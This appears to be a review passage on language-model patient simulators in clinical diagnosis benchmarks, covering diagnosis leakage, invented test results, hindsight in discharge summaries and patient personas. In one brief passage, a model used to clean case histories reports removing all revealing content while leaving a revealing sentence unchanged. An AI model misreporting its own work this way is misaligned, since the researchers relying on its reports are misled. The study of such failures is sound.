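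The 66.0% in the second row looks odd, because that patient had no access to the test results. Some results may have remained in the medical history it received. Restricting access also doesn't stop a model from inventing results, so the patient may have made some up. These could count towards the figure, because the measure of arbitrary disclosure includes unsupported findings and a search for listed words can't easily distinguish a leaked blood count from an invented one.

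Each safeguard alone lowered test-related disclosure by 20 or 21 points, while the two together lowered it by 73.5, probably because each catches disclosures the other misses. When one simulator holds the whole record, the self-check may let a correct blood count through because it matches the record. Dividing access to the record addresses this, but an invented count still gets through if nothing checks the reply.

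The self-check seems to have reduced other disclosures much more than divided access did. The percentages are consistent with two test questions per case, or 200 per setup. If that is right, and every test-related disclosure also counts as an arbitrary one, there were about 109 other disclosures with neither safeguard, 89 with divided access alone, 19 with the self-check alone and 7 with both.

These results don't show how much better it is to withhold the diagnosis from the simulator than to firmly instruct it not to reveal it, because none of the four setups seems to have combined a single simulator with an ordinary instruction to keep the diagnosis secret. The 47.2% figure is also a poor estimate of how often a typical simulator would leak the diagnosis, because most simulators have such an instruction in their prompts and doctor models seldom ask patients for their complete records.

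### Does the self-check block legitimate answers?

A simulated patient that refuses 84.7% of improper questions might also refuse some proper ones. Chen and colleagues checked for this in 98 ordinary conversations in which Qwen3-32B played the doctor. Only a small fraction of the 393 patient replies contained refusal wording. Most of those expressed normal uncertainty about symptoms, history or medicines, and only two were responses to requests for a diagnosis or results.

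This is good evidence that the patient rarely refuses ordinary questions outright. It doesn't show that the self-check leaves legitimate answers unchanged, because it can also revise a reply. If it removed a symptom from one of Ms Brandt's answers, the search would miss the change because the shortened answer would contain no refusal wording.

A direct test would ask the patient the same ordinary questions with the self-check on and off, then count the correct facts missing when it is on. ClinVerse already records which facts each patient reveals, but the paper doesn't report this comparison, so the self-check's effect on how much information models obtain remains unmeasured. Weighted by importance, Qwen3-32B obtained only about 14% of the information available from patients, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, obtained about 36%. Qwen3-32B asked only about four questions per conversation,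 which could explain its low figure even if the self-check removed no correct facts.

### STAGE-Med: counting written names

*STAGE-Med* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions and a filter to keep the simulated patient from revealing the diagnosis. The paper is mainly about a team of diagnostic models, tested on 500 MIMIC-IV cases. A single model plays both the patient and the hospital's results system. It is instructed not to name or imply a disease, and to describe scans without the radiologist's conclusion. A second prompt is then used to remove disease names from its replies.

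The researchers audited this simulator with 500 probes: 100 each about the patient's history, laboratory tests, imaging and microbiology, and 100 adversarial ones designed to draw out the diagnosis. An LLM judge found the diagnosis in 14 replies (2.8%) before the filter removed disease names and in 8 (1.6%) afterwards. Four of those eight replies were to adversarial probes.

The eight remaining disclosures are hard to avoid because the finding and the diagnosis have the same name, as with a broken rib, an aortic aneurysm or a faint. A doctor model that orders a chest X-ray should learn that a rib is broken, so it would be harsh to count most of these disclosures as failures.

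The measure is the bigger problem. Li and colleagues told the judge to count only the literal name of the patient's main diagnosis and to ignore anything implied by findings, values or treatments. Suppose Ms Brandt said that the hospital had given her water tablets and told her to weigh herself every morning. Many doctors would think of heart failure, but the judge would record no disclosure. The simulator's prompt allows this kind of answer because it lets the patient describe treatments.

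By the same standard, the stories that Holtzman and West collected would have a leak rate of zero. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, given up to 20 guesses per story, named the exact secret word in 14 of 30. *ClinDEF* (2025) uses a similarly narrow definition when it reports that clinicians found no direct disclosure of the diagnosis in 99.0% of 200 simulated cases. Removing names can also leave most of the useful clues in a case, as Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*

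Leaks that don't name the disease are difficult to measure because a patient's symptoms are supposed to point toward the diagnosis. One option would be to ask two copies of a patient the same questions, with the diagnosis in only one copy's prompt. If another model could guess the disease more often from that copy's replies, the difference would be a leak, whether or not the replies named it. Neither paper reports such a test.

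### Tests that nobody performed

A simulated hospital can also reveal information by reporting that a test result is missing, as Nori and colleagues found with the reply "Not Available". If a doctor model requests a troponin test, which checks the blood for signs of heart damage, and the reply is that none was done, the model can infer that nobody seriously suspected a heart attack.

Real records contain many clues of this kind. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with a patient's odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. They compared the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better.

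STAGE-Med allows the clue. If the record has no related result, the simulator replies, "That test was not performed." Li and colleagues argue that a language model has no reliable basis for making up a result, and that a test the real doctors didn't order should count as an unreasonable request. The first argument is strong, but the second assumes that the real doctors ordered every test worth ordering. The simulator also doesn't apply this standard consistently. It has access to only the first day of each admission, so it will say that a scan from the second day was never performed, even though the real doctors ordered it.

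Answering "normal" hides the missing result but may be false. If Ms Brandt's hospital never measured NT-proBNP, a blood marker that is usually raised in heart failure, a normal result would point the doctor model away from the right diagnosis. If its less obvious requests often came back normal, the model could also learn to treat "normal" as "not in the record".

The remaining option is to generate a plausible result, as Nori and colleagues did. ClinVerse does this with ClinLab, a small model trained on MIMIC-IV laboratory results. ClinLab learned to predict one hidden result at a time from the rest of the record. In testing, half of its predictions fell within 3.7% of the true value, and it identified 76.9% of abnormal results.

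That test covers only measured results. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) describes the value of an unperformed test as "structurally undefined". Ms Brandt had some level of NT-proBNP in her blood, but nobody measured it, so there is no recorded value to check a prediction against. A generated result is therefore a deliberate invention, however plausible it looks. ClinLab may also be biased toward abnormal results, because its training data included every abnormal measurement but only some of the normal ones.

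ClinLab receives the patient's diagnoses as input, so its output could reveal what ClinVerse withholds from the simulated patient. Zhu and colleagues found that giving the diagnosis to other generators of laboratory results made those results at most 1.4 points more revealing, but they did not test scan reports, whose wording could reveal more.

Chen and colleagues also compared using ClinLab for missing tests with returning an empty answer. Doctor models named the right disease category in 39.2% of cases with empty answers and 35.6% with ClinLab, while accuracy on the specific diagnosis hardly changed (31.9% against 31.7%). The researchers suggest that the models used the gaps as clues. ClinLab's mistakes could also have misled the models, although replacing 20% of the real results with its predictions did not lower accuracy in another experiment. The difference could also be due to chance,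 since scores in the main experiments often varied by two or three points between runs.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) has a language model write study results before testing begins and checks them for explicit mentions of the diagnosis. Every doctor model that requests the same study then receives the same result, and a physician could review the results in advance. But it fills in missing vital signs with fixed default values, so patients with very different illnesses can have the same invented pulse.

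ClinVerse mixes recorded and invented results in a single laboratory report. A tester needs to tell them apart, but the doctor model shouldn't be able to. If the software marked each invented value in a log hidden from the doctor model, the tester could see which diagnoses depended on invented values and score those cases separately. Chen and colleagues say this kind of analysis still has to be done.

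## Records written after the diagnosis was known: the HINDAUDIT study

ClinVerse and STAGE-Med are designed to stop the simulator from giving away the diagnosis, but a record can make a case too easy without naming any disease. Many simulators take their facts from discharge summaries, whose writers usually know the diagnosis and choose and describe the symptoms with it in mind.

Suppose Ms Brandt tells the nurse at the emergency desk that she is worn out, that her shoes don't fit, and that she has had a cough since her nephew's birthday. The nurse types "leg swelling, fatigue". Five days later, a doctor who knows she has heart failure writes that she came in with three weeks of ankle swelling and breathlessness when lying flat. The doctor leaves out the cough, which turned out to be a cold. The summary is true, so a simulator that sticks to it would pass any check of fidelity. But the doctor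 has already separated the clues from the distractions, and the ability to do that is a large part of what a diagnostic test is supposed to measure. This hindsight is what the MIRA study's referee meant by a "perfect historian".

Some hindsight in a patient's history is easy to see, such as a test result or diagnosis that nobody could have known on arrival. The chest-pain test in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* uses 9,302 emergency visits, and its researchers had a language model remove such information from each history. The model removed test results from 8,356 histories and diagnoses from 4,754. Hindsight is much harder to correct when it affects which symptoms were recorded and how they were worded, and Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters.

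### Three routes into a test

HINDAUDIT audits tests in which a model reads a short case, orders examinations and then names a diagnosis. These tests have no simulated patient to answer questions. If the model orders a blood test that the hospital never did, a second model makes up the result.

A typical example is DiagGym, which Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained on MIMIC-IV records to generate test results. Hindsight could enter such a system in three places:

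1. The result simulator is given the final diagnosis.
2. The result simulator also reads the patient's history from the discharge summary.
3. The tested model reads a case text that another language model wrote from the same hospital record.

Designers have worried most about revealing the diagnosis itself. Qiu and colleagues filter out case texts that name it. Nori and colleagues told their gatekeeper, which also knows the diagnosis, not to give hints, and they say the gatekeeper removes the hindsight bias found in published cases.

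Zhu and colleagues measured each route separately on 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, with one admission per patient and 50 groups of diagnoses. They left out injuries, mental disorders and transfers from other hospitals.

### Telling the simulator the diagnosis

To test the simulators, the researchers trained statistical classifiers, which they call judges, to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results. They gave these judges simulated results for 460 patients. If a simulator with access to the diagnosis had shaped its results to fit that diagnosis, the judges should have predicted it more accurately.

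The five simulators, including DiagGym, hardly improved the judges' accuracy. The largest increase was the 1.4 percentage points mentioned earlier. One reason may be that the discharge history already contained much of the answer. A simple text classifier identified the right group from the history alone in 55.9% of cases, while a judge reading all the real examination results did so in 40.0%.

The history had a small effect of its own. Judges gave the true diagnosis a probability 1.4 to 5.9 points higher when they used results from simulators that received the history and the diagnosis than when they used results from simulators that received only the patient's sex and main complaint.

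Simulated results were still less informative than real ones. Zhu and colleagues express this as *signal retention*. If $\bar{p}_{\text{real}}$ and $\bar{p}_{\text{sim}}$ are the average probabilities that a judge gives the true diagnosis from real and simulated results, and $c = 1/50$ is the probability from guessing, then

$$\text{Retention}=\frac{\bar{p}_{\text{sim}}-c}{\bar{p}_{\text{real}}-c}$$

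As an invented example, if the figures were 0.22 for real results and 0.07 for simulated ones, subtracting 0.02 from each would give a retention of 0.05/0.20, or 25%. When simulators generated each result from the patient's profile alone, DiagGym retained 72% of the signal, while general models prompted to act as gatekeepers retained 16% to 32%. With a more flexible judge, the gatekeepers' retention was 43% to 62%, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

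This doesn't rule out a problem with the gatekeepers. Real patients often have normal results where a textbook would predict abnormal ones. A gatekeeper given the history and the diagnosis changed 61% of these normal results to the expected abnormal ones, compared with 39% when it was given only the complaint and the patient's sex. In 175 cases of diseases that blood and urine tests usually reveal, a tested model that used the results listed the right diagnosis in its top five more often with the better-informed gatekeeper, by 9.1 percentage points. The researchers chose this group of diseases after the main test had shown no effect, so the difference is only a reason to look further.

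### What the tested model reads

The case text mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues prepared four versions of each of 1,053 cases and had four language models pick the most likely of the 50 diagnosis groups without ordering any tests. The arrival information was the patient's sex, the nurse's triage record (main complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), allergies, and past and family medical history. The benchmark-style summary followed DiagGym's instructions to describe the patient's condition before reaching hospital, and had passed DiagGym's filter for diagnosis names.

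| What the models read | Mean accuracy | With diagnosis terms deleted | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% |
| Arrival information | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% |
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% |

The summary therefore added 14.2 points over the arrival information, and the full discharge history added 19.8. The gain from the summary was especially large for bowel obstruction (48 points), stroke (34) and heart failure (32). It disappeared for diagnoses that are themselves symptoms, such as headache or nausea, where the main complaint already gives the answer.

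### Why deleting names doesn't help

Deleting diagnosis terms from all four versions lowered every score by three to five points but barely changed the gaps, which were then 14.8 and 20.3 points. When the researchers deleted both the diagnosis terms and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history from the summaries, a text classifier was still right in 49.9% of cases, 14 points above its score on the main complaint alone.

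Most of the words the classifier relied on describe symptoms, such as "melena" (black, tarry stools) for bleeding in the gut and "orthopnea" (breathlessness when lying flat) for heart failure. A filter based on a list of disease names would miss both words, and deleting them would remove symptoms a doctor needs to know.

A filter can even add a clue to the diagnosis. Replacing each diagnosis term with a placeholder, instead of deleting it, raised the classifier's accuracy on the summaries from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often, and where, the doctor had named the disease. The placeholders hardly affected the two language models the researchers checked, so the blanks in the MIRA reports are unlikely to have helped MIRA much.

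### Could the writing style explain it?

Language models may simply read the continuous prose of a benchmark summary better than the list of fragments in a triage record. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite the arrival information under the same instructions. This raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Averaged over five models, accuracy was still 13.2 points higher with the original summaries than with the rewritten arrival information, and 18.8 points higher with the discharge histories.

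This is good evidence that style explains little of the gap. It doesn't rule out an effect of length or detail, because rewriting a short record as prose adds no facts. The gap also depended on the wording of the tested model's prompt. With a different prompt, one model's gain from the summary fell from 14.9 to 10.0 points, and its gain from the discharge history fell from 20.7 to 7.1.

The researchers found the gap only after their planned tests of the simulators had failed to find leakage. A pattern found this way may be a fluke, so before testing a second set of 1,091 patients, they wrote down that the finding would count as replicated only if both gaps were statistically significant and at least five points wide. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The patients were new, but their records came from the same hospital and went through the same data preparation, so the replication provides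 little evidence about other hospitals.

An earlier planned test of the summaries had failed. It compared two classifiers, one reading summaries and the other reading main complaints, by the average probability each assigned to the true diagnosis. The averages were nearly equal because the summary classifier was much less confident in its answers, even though it was right 13.4 points more often. The researchers still report the test as failed, which makes their account of the later replication easier to trust.

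### Higher scores, nearly the same ranking

In another experiment, six models could order up to eight examinations and see the real results before deciding. They scored 7.2 points higher on average when they started from the summary than from the arrival information, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. For the five models that took part in both experiments, being able to order examinations roughly halved the summary's advantage, so examinations can evidently supply some of the information missing from a less detailed case text.

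The ranking hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Six models make 15 pairs, and only one pair changed order between the summary and the arrival information:

$$\tau=\frac{14-1}{15}\approx 0.87$$

A tau of 1 would mean identical rankings. The exception was Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4, which had similar scores. Qwen2.5-32B led by 0.7 points with the summary and trailed by 2.6 with the arrival information, because the summary raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 8.2 points and Phi-4's by only 4.9. The same kind of unequal benefit could have affected the comparison between MIRA and the physicians. Here it was small enough to matter only for models with similar scores, but developers often want to compare such models.

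### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The 14.2-point gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. An emergency doctor would learn much of what the summary contains by asking when the trouble began and what makes it worse. The arrival information lacks this history because MIMIC-IV includes no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time. The gap therefore combines the effects of hindsight and ordinary history-taking, which can't be separated with these data.

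Much of the difference could come simply from the full story containing more information. The four models did no better with the arrival information than with just the patient's sex and main complaint, so the comparison is effectively between a full story and a few words. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* rejects the triage record as a starting point, arguing that a model with so little information could do little except order every test.

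Other evidence suggests that selecting facts can help a lot even when nobody adds anything. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared two ways of giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 facts about 181 cases. When the model made three requests for facts without knowing what they would return, it diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly. When it first read the whole case, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts, a fresh copy given only those facts diagnosed 73.5% correctly. The first method sometimes supplied fewer facts because some requests returned nothing new, but with equal numbers of facts, the selected ones still led to 63.0% accuracy. Selection probably has a smaller effect in discharge summaries, because doctors don't choose the facts in them to help someone guess the disease.

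Zhu and colleagues kept the patient data on their own machines, which limited them to open models with at most 72 billion parameters, all well behind the current leaders. A stronger model might gain less from a tidy history because it can do more with a messy one, or gain more because it detects subtler cues. Larger models still struggle with early evidence. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several other models only what emergency departments had recorded by the time of admission. Without further training, the models found between 3% and 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer rather than read from the record. That study didn't include discharge histories, so it can't show how much hindsight would have helped.

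### From case texts to patients who talk

HINDAUDIT did not include a simulated patient that answers questions, so applying its findings to conversational simulators is an inference. That inference is reasonable for the MIRA patient and others built on discharge notes, because their answers come from the same kind of text. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), which tested emergency triage tools with a simulated patient built on MIMIC-IV histories, acknowledges that such notes may reflect the doctor's interpretation and are not the patient's own account.

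Conversation could weaken the effect, because the tested model has to ask for each clue and "I can't breathe when I lie down" gives less away than "orthopnea". But a common rule for simulated patients, that they deny every unrecorded symptom, could strengthen it. If the summary leaves out Ms Brandt's cough, the simulated Ms Brandt will say that she has no cough, and the doctor's omission will give the tested model a false reason to rule out a chest infection. The Peking University scripts avoid some of this by including symptoms unrelated to the disease.

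A direct test would need two simulated patients for each admission, one built from the discharge summary and one from notes or recordings made on arrival. If tested models scored higher with the first, the difference would estimate the effect of hindsight much better than a comparison with a triage record.

### Building cases from arrival-time information

Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from what staff documented when the patient arrived, or at least reporting a model's score on that information alongside its main score. The second option takes little work and would show readers how much the case text contributes to the main score.

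Choosing sections of the discharge summary by their headings isn't enough to remove hindsight. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) made "admission notes" by keeping the sections assumed to be known at admission, including the history of present illness, which the doctor wrote afterwards.

Rewriting the history removes only part of the problem. The model that cleaned the histories for *Diagnosing Before the Answer* sometimes reported that it had removed everything when it had left a revealing sentence unchanged, so the researchers added a rule-based check that sent faulty texts back for rewriting up to twice. Even a perfect rewrite could only remove information from the history, not restore details that had been left out, such as Ms Brandt's cough.

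*EarlyDx* uses timestamps instead. For 154,834 emergency visits, it keeps only records dated no later than the decision to admit the patient, and it takes its answers from the emergency visit rather than the discharge summary. Even so, a language model used to check the answers classified 30.4% of the recorded diagnoses as impossible to derive from the evidence available by then, and the researchers excluded these from scoring. Removing hindsight from a case therefore requires checking the answer key too, because otherwise the test will penalize models for missing diagnoses that the evidence did not yet support.

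*EarlyDx* dates a laboratory result by when the event took place, typically 1.2 hours before the result could be read. Its records also contain no account of the illness in the patient's own words, so a simulated patient built on them would have to answer most questions with an invention, a denial or "I don't know". Simulating a conversation with a patient requires a fuller source from the time of arrival, such as the emergency doctor's first note or a recording of the consultation.

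## Giving the simulated patient a personality: PatientSim and later systems

A patient simulated from a discharge note tends to give clear answers, because a doctor has already put the story in order. Some designers try to make the patient more lifelike by giving it an anxious temperament, a poor memory or a limited vocabulary. These traits can make it harder to get the facts, which is often difficult with real patients too.

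### Thirty-seven kinds of patient

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 patient profiles built from MIMIC-IV's notes and emergency-department tables. Each profile has 24 items covering the current visit, medical history and social background. Every patient has one of five conditions: heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, urinary tract infection or blocked bowel. The researchers chose these partly because a doctor can tell them apart through conversation alone.

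The patient's prompt combines a profile with a persona, which has four parts. The personality can be neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive or verbose. Command of the language can be basic, intermediate or advanced, and recall of medical history can be high or low. The fourth part is confusion, for people who arrive at the hospital dazed. A highly confused patient always has a neutral personality, intermediate language and high recall, because otherwise it would be hard to tell which trait was making the patient seem confused. The first three parts combine into 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 personas, and the highly confused patient is the 37th.

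### Playing the part and keeping to the facts

Eight models each played the patient, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how well each model portrayed its personas on a four-point scale. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, had the highest average score at 3.68, and the lowest average was 3.31. Most models had trouble portraying impatience and distrust, perhaps because safety training discourages hostile language.

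The judge also checked each sentence of the replies against the patient's profile. Among sentences about something in the profile, Llama 3.3 contradicted it 1.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models. A small Qwen model had the highest rate, 6.1%.

Invented details were far more common than contradictions, because PatientSim lets the patient fill gaps in the profile. About 39% of Llama 3.3's sentences contained at least one detail that was not in the profile, and the other models ranged from 32% to 49%. Four general practitioners rated the plausibility of these sentences at an average of 3.91 out of 4. That is reassuring for teaching, where a student needs a believable patient, but less so for testing, because a plausible detail can still point to the wrong disease, and two doctor models that ask the same question may receive different details.

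The same practitioners held 108 conversations with the Llama 3.3 patient, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4 over six criteria, including personality, recall and realism. However, they knew which persona to expect, so they may have noticed traits they would otherwise have missed. The automated judge gave none of the eight models more than 3.37 for realism. It is hard to know which ratings to trust, because *PatientHub* (2026) warns, citing earlier studies, that LLM judges' fidelity scores can agree weakly with experts' ratings or even reverse them.

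*Think Like a Doctor* modifies PatientSim to make the patient vaguer, so that it says, for example, that its belly "feels weird". Physicians compared the two versions' replies at the same point in 41 conversations. They preferred the vaguer reply in 19, the original in 10, and found the two comparable in 12. A margin of that size could be due to chance, and the physicians agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

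### When good acting counts as an error

Suppose Ms Brandt has low recall. When asked about her medicines, she says she takes something for her knee but can't remember its name. She also says nobody in her family has had any serious illness, because she has forgotten her mother's diabetes. Both replies suit the role, but the second contradicts the record. Under a plain fidelity score, it would count as an error, and a patient who forgot nothing would get full marks.

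Measures of over-disclosure have the same problem with a verbose patient, who is supposed to volunteer information. Even leakage becomes harder to judge, because a patient may guess the diagnosis. In one of PatientSim's printed conversations, an overanxious patient asks whether she might have pneumonia, one of the five conditions in the test. Real patients often guess like this, but a correct guess would help the doctor model as much as a leak would.

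The two aims also conflict in practice. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a Chinese medical model, measured how well DeepSeek-V3 kept to the record when playing a patient and avoided revealing personal details unrelated to the question. Both scores fell significantly when psychological information was added to its prompt. In *MentalHospital*, a patient without the component that shapes its manner could stay factual but seem unrealistic, while one without selective retrieval could be expressive but harder to control.

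One response is to rate each quality separately. For *GPAgentBench-2K*, physicians judged whether each reply agreed with the record, whether a real patient could have said it, and whether the patient's behavior over the whole conversation matched the persona. They found 93.8% of replies realistic. A patient with poor recall was supposed to give vague or incomplete answers, which need not contradict the record. This instruction avoids the conflict when the patient forgets a name, but not when she forgets that her mother had diabetes and denies it.

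A more thorough solution is to write down in advance what the patient will get wrong. If Ms Brandt's script says that she has forgotten her mother's diabetes, denying it is correct, but denying that she takes ibuprofen is still an error. The grader then compares her replies with the script instead of with the truth. This takes more preparation than a general instruction to be forgetful, but with a general instruction the model chooses which facts to forget and may choose differently each time.

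### Composite patients from All of Us

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) measured invented facts separately from misstated ones. Its data came from All of Us, a large American research program that collects health records. The simulated patients all have depression, but none corresponds to a real person. Software starts with an age and sex, then adds diagnoses, medicines and procedures that help predict how well people respond to antidepressants, checking that the combination is statistically reasonable. Each profile contains about eight facts, compared with about 99 in a typical All of Us record.

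Each patient also has one of five ways of speaking. Three reflect different levels of health literacy (the ability to understand and use medical information), and the other two are typical of depression and of anxiety about illness. The patient can also cooperate, lose track of the conversation, or be hostile.

Every fact in the profile has a number. To answer a question, the patient model selects the relevant facts and rewords each to suit the patient, so "individual psychotherapy" might become "talked to someone". It then writes a reply with tags showing which words express which fact. Software removes the tags before the tested system receives the reply, but graders can use them to check each fact against its source.

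The graders labeled a fact *accurate* if the reply preserved its meaning, *inaccurate* if the reply distorted it, and *unsupported* if it was not in the profile. Over 500 conversations, an LLM judge labeled 96.6% of 8,210 medical facts accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported.

The 2.3% is probably too low. In a sample of 100 conversations, two human annotators found 109 unsupported statements, while the judge found only 76 and often disagreed with them about which statements were unsupported. Most were small additions, such as vitamins, ibuprofen or a headache. Even so, the rate is far below PatientSim's 39%. The two figures use different units, since PatientSim counts any sentence that contains something new. PatientSim's patients are also allowed to fill gaps, while these patients answer from numbered facts.

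The researchers also tested the graders by secretly replacing some of the facts with similar ones, such as "diabetes" with "prediabetes". The two annotators agreed much less often on these, with a kappa of 0.30 compared with 0.73 for all the facts together. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge had similar difficulty, so the simulator may have made subtle errors that nobody noticed.

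The patient's behavior affected accuracy more than any way of speaking did. When the patient was cooperative, 0.4% of the facts were unsupported, compared with 10.0% when it was distracted, because a patient who goes off topic needs details that the profile doesn't supply. The hostile patient's replies were the most accurate (99.3%). They tended to be terse, which left less room for mistakes.

These personas were at least recognizable. Annotators asked to infer the patient's assigned behavior from the conversation were nearly always right, and they usually identified the way of speaking too. This is stronger evidence than PatientSim's ratings, which came from practitioners who already knew the persona. It shows that the personas differ from one another, but not that real people with limited health literacy talk like the simulated ones.

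### What health literacy did to the tested system

The tested system was a chatbot that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. It searches a list of standard medical terms for the 20 that best match what the patient said, and a language model picks one. Only that term reaches the part of the system that makes the recommendation.

The chatbot found the right term for 81.9% of facts when the patient had high health literacy, 69.6% at the middle level and 47.6% at the lowest. The F1 score of its recommendations also fell, from 0.73 to 0.48. Distracted and hostile behavior changed the recommendations too, but the effect depended on how the patient spoke. Shawon and colleagues point out that limited health literacy is more common among people with severe depression, so the system may work worst for the patients with the greatest need.

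The size of the problem depends on how vaguely the simulated patients speak. A patient with limited literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves, while a highly literate one says "fluoxetine, 20 milligrams". No system can identify the drug from the first description without asking a follow-up question. The graders were also lenient about such wording and accepted "happy pills" as accurate for Prozac. A reply could therefore count as fully faithful to the record while leaving out what the chatbot needed to know. Shawon and colleagues have not yet compared their simulated patients with real ones, so the 34-point drop is good evidence of a weakness in the chatbot but a poor estimate of how often real patients would encounter it.

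Details that the simulated patient made up may also have affected the chatbot's recommendations. The chatbot recorded 151 items that were not in any patient's profile, 84 of them medicines. The researchers attribute these items to elaboration during the conversation. If a distracted patient mentions a painkiller that the simulator made up, the chatbot is right to record it, but its advice is then based partly on a medicine that is not in the patient's profile.

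### Labels that turn into caricatures

A persona can also distort the illness. In *The Average Patient* (2026), an automated interviewer rated simulated patients' depression with the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire. It put 42% to 61% of the patients given a real person's symptom profile in the right severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those given just a severity level. When the given level was anything from mild to moderately severe, the interviewer rated the depression as more severe than that in at least 99% of interviews.

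The errors probably came from the patient model, since the interviewer identified 96% to 98% of symptoms correctly in patients with real profiles. The word "depressed" most likely led the patient model to report nearly every symptom of depression. Scoring the interviewer against the stated severity would have halved its measured accuracy because the patient model exaggerated the symptoms.

Labels such as age, sex or ethnicity could also lead a model to play a caricature, which in this case would be a stereotype. If a model played every patient over 80 as forgetful, for example, a tester might conclude that a doctor model served older people badly when the fault was in how the patients were simulated. Specific facts and scripted behavior make this less likely than a one-word description does.

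### Patients who withhold and patients who make things up

Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, wrote such scripts for 85 cases based on medical school examinations. They varied five behaviors: how consistent the patient's story is, how well the patient understands the illness, how clearly the patient speaks, how much the patient reveals, and the patient's attitude to the doctor. Each behavior had a moderate and an extreme form. These ten variations, a cooperative patient and six combinations of extreme behaviors made 17 versions of each patient. Five leading models of early 2026 each interviewed every version, producing 7,225 conversations.

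The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for some of these versions.

| Patient | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| Vague | 89.4 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 69.4 | 72.9 |
| Withholding | 76.5 | 74.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 63.5 |
| Fabricating | 60.0 | 63.5 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| Withholding and fabricating | 52.9 | 47.1 | 29.4 | 38.8 | 32.9 |

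Vague speech made no significant difference in MedDialBench, although it greatly hurt performance in the antidepressant study. The doctor models in MedDialBench could ask again and work out what the patient meant, whereas the antidepressant study's chatbot had to match each statement to a standard term. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their unclear patients said as much as the clear ones. A patient who is both vague and brief might be harder to diagnose.

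Fabrication lowered accuracy the most, by 22.4 points on average compared with 9.9 for withholding, even though the fabricating patients still revealed nearly as many true facts as the cooperative ones. A false symptom can lead a doctor model to another disease, whereas a model that lacks a fact may still reason correctly from the others.

The two behaviors together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. If they acted independently, each would reduce accuracy by its own proportion. With average accuracies of 78.8% for the cooperative patient, 56.5% for the fabricating one and 68.9% for the withholding one, the expected accuracy for both is

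$$\frac{0.565\times 0.689}{0.788}\approx 0.49$$

The models reached only 40.2%. In one case, for example, a 59-year-old man has brief attacks of vertigo when he moves his head, caused by a harmless inner-ear disorder. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only exaggerated how long the attack lasted or only kept quiet about what triggered it. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, or "mini-stroke". Only Qwen 3.5 Plus asked whether the attack had begun just after he changed the position of his head.

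Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can make up for withheld facts but not for false ones. The claim about false facts is well supported, since models that asked many questions were misled about as often as the others. It is less certain that better questioning makes up for withheld facts. DeepSeek V3.2 asked the most questions but lost 11.7 points when the patient withheld facts, more than Claude Opus 4.6, which asked about half as many.

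These results also suggest that symptoms an ordinary patient model makes up by accident may distort scores more than facts it leaves out, because a doctor model can't distinguish an accidental invention from a scripted lie. Accidental inventions probably do less harm than Luo and colleagues' scripted lies, which were meant to mislead, because most of them fit the rest of the case. But an invention that fits the case too well inflates the score by making the right diagnosis easier.

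The patient's behavior affected the ranking as well as the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place to GPT-5.4 when the patient fabricated symptoms, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third to last when the patient both fabricated symptoms and withheld information. Each case counts for 1.2 points, so chance may explain some of these changes. But a developer who tests only with cooperative patients could easily choose a different model from one who tests with difficult ones.

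### Changing the model behind the patient

Claude Opus 4.5 played every patient in MedDialBench. Before choosing it, the researchers gave four models a script with every behavior at its extreme and checked for nine specific actions, such as hiding night sweats at first. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld a little but otherwise cooperated. If it had played every patient, the tested models would probably have scored higher, and difficult patients might have seemed easy to handle.

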